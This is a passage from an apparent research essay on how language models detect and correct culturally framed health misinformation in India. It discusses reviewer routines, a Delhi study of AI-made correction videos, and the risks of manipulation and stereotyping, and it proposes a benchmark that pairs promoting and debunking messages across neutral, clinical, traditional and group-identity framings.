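5. The model labels everything again.

They report no results from using it, so its benefit is unknown. Their earlier figures give an idea of the work involved. GPT-5 applied about 1,990 labels to the 100 transcripts. Rebuttal, moral obligation and othering ("us" against "them") were among the labels people disagreed about most, and made up about 6% of the labels judged. At that rate, people would have to check roughly 130 labels, which might take an afternoon. Adding appeals to authority, another disputed label, would raise the total to about 420.

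The routine sends people only labels that the model has applied, so to find the appeals the model missed, a few people would need to read some transcripts in full without seeing the labels first. The researchers should also set some transcripts aside until the end, because a prompt they have revised to fix mistakes in one set will look better on that set.

The routine also depends on reviewers who know the region. Most of Munir's team knew South Asia well, which helped them recognise what cow urine means there. *TALES* needed annotators from 71 regions to cover India in more detail. A platform could hire one Hindi speaker much more cheaply, but that person may not know how people in Gujarat or Bengal would understand a video.

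### Answering in the audience's own terms

A model could write that no trial has shown cow urine to treat cancer, or it could make the same point in language that appeals to a family's faith. Facts alone don't always persuade people. In *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025), people resisted a chatbot that used only facts but argued from values opposed to their own, though the study didn't test corrections. In *Designing Around Stigma* (2026), a menstrual-health chatbot had trouble engaging with local explanations of illness, which the researchers consider unscientific but important to women's choices about food and treatment.

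*Durably Reducing Belief in Women's Health Misinformation Through Culturally Adaptive AI Videos* is the closest experiment on AI-made corrections. It studied 434 women in Delhi with little schooling. Some watched a 12-minute AI-generated video in which "Ganga Devi", who looked like a local health worker, corrected ten false beliefs. Others watched "Amy", who looked Western, deliver the same Hindi script. A third group saw no video.

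Women who watched Ganga Devi improved by 0.12 on a scale from −1 (full belief in the misinformation) to +1 (full rejection), while those who watched Amy improved by 0.06. The difference disappeared after two weeks but returned after three. By then it was 0.19 for beliefs that families enforce, such as blaming women for infertility, and 0.04 for gaps in medical knowledge.

The paper's headline figure, a 30% reduction in belief, overstates the effect. It compares Ganga Devi's viewers after the video with a group that saw no video, but her viewers were already ahead by 0.164 before they watched, which is more than half of the final gap of 0.285. Measured from their own starting point, they moved about 15% of the way to full rejection. Amy is also an odd comparison, because a Western-looking woman speaking Hindi may have distracted viewers. An Indian doctor from another city would have been a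 fairer comparison.

Both videos used the same script, so the experiment doesn't show whether religious wording helps. The best evidence on that is still Chauchard and Badrinathan's test of human-written corrections that quoted Hindu scripture.

The Delhi results also raise a worry about manipulation. Both presenters introduced themselves as artificial, but about half of the viewers later judged the woman on screen to be real. Ganga Devi's viewers changed their minds more than the other presenter's viewers did, but they didn't report feeling more personally addressed. A familiar face persuaded them without their noticing why, and a company could use the same method to sell cow urine distillate.

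Avoiding persuasion also has risks. In *Breaking Bad Financial Habits* (2026), researchers told some chatbots to correct people's financial misconceptions and others only to discuss them. The chatbots told to correct misconceptions did so, and worked best on the most deeply held ones. Those told only to discuss them pushed back inconsistently and could leave people more convinced.

Stereotyping is another problem. A model that replies to Hindi with a verse from the Gita may be talking to a Muslim, an atheist or a Hindu who finds it patronising. It may also get the details wrong, as when models wrote Urdu stories in which Muslim characters were cremated. *Multilingual in Name Only* found that more proofreading by a model can fix grammar but not mistakes like that.

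A model probably does best when it responds to the reasons a person gives and doesn't guess at others. If the daughter writes that her family trusts gomutra because of its place in worship, the model can reply that its place in worship doesn't depend on whether it treats tumours. This is true, and she raised the subject herself. But if the model told her that scripture requires surgery, it would be making the same kind of argument as the promoter, though for a better cause. One possible test is whether she would object if she knew why the model had chosen its words.

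She may also need help with her relatives. In the Delhi interviews, 17% of the women named a social risk of passing the video on. One said that her husband and mother-in-law "may feel I am acting too clever". Models may be poor at anticipating such problems, since the typical Urdu story in *Multilingual in Name Only* contained no negative relationship. One Delhi woman wanted somebody of her own who would explain things in her language "and not scold". A model can explain things in her language without scolding her or pretending to be Hindu.

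### A decisive test

All of these remedies would be easier to judge if researchers knew how much cultural framing causes models to fail. A test with matched wording could measure this by putting each medical claim into four framings, with a promoting and a debunking form of each. One set might look like this in English:

| Framing | Promoting | Debunking |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | Cow urine distillate cures fatty liver. | There is no good evidence that cow urine distillate cures fatty liver. |
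| Clinical | Oral cow urine distillate cures hepatic steatosis. | There is no good evidence that oral cow urine distillate cures hepatic steatosis. |
| Traditional | As our grandparents knew, cow urine distillate cures fatty liver. | We honour our grandparents' ways, but there is no good evidence that cow urine distillate cures fatty liver. |
| Group identity | We Hindus know that cow urine distillate cures fatty liver. | We Hindus revere the cow, but there is no good evidence that its urine, distilled, cures fatty liver. |

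Native speakers should write all eight messages in Hindi first and then translate them into English, making 16 versions of each claim. Adding eight machine-translated versions would show what the cow-urine studies may have lost by using machine translation. Sattigeri's three sets of prompts are a partial precedent, but they measured agreement with users and didn't separate appeals to tradition from appeals to identity.

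Half of the claims should be true, such as the claim that oral rehydration solution helps children with diarrhoea. For these, the message promoting the claim is accurate and the message debunking it is misinformation.

Rewording a claim can change its meaning. *Judging by the Cover* (2026), which removes superficial clues from true-or-false tests, checks rewrites for features such as length and negative words and rejects any that alter the claim. One rejected rewrite of the claim that juice cleanses remove toxins limited it to people with a "sluggish liver" and made it less certain. Annotators from the region where people would hear the message should also check that rewording has not changed the claim. They should say what they think each message implies and whether anyone would talk that way. Both devout and secular annotators should take part, and the researchers should report where annotators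 disagree.

The test needs many claims. If models miss 10% of the misleading messages in neutral wording and 20% in traditional wording, detecting that difference with 80% probability would take about 200 misleading claims, or somewhat fewer if the analysis pairs the two wordings of each claim. Testers should give current models each message in a fresh conversation, without first asking them to rate its credibility, because Kanaan and colleagues found that the rating changes what models do next.

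For every combination of framing, language and stance, researchers should report misses as a share of the misleading messages and, separately, wrongful flags as a share of the acceptable ones. Different patterns would point to different causes:

| Result | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| More misses with traditional or group-identity wording, in both languages | The cultural appeal sways the model |
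| More misses in Hindi with all four framings | The model is weaker in Hindi |
| More misses with traditional wording only after machine translation | The translation loses the cue |
| More wrongful flags on traditional debunking only | The model mistakes respectful corrections for promotion |
| Fewer misses but more wrongful flags on everything traditional | The model distrusts tradition in general |

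The same messages could then test the remedies. Suppose that, among messages that appeal to tradition, a warning cut the share of misinformation the model missed from 20% to 10% but raised the share of debunking it wrongly flagged from 5% to 40%. The model would then wrongly flag more messages from the doctors whom devout families are most likely to believe.
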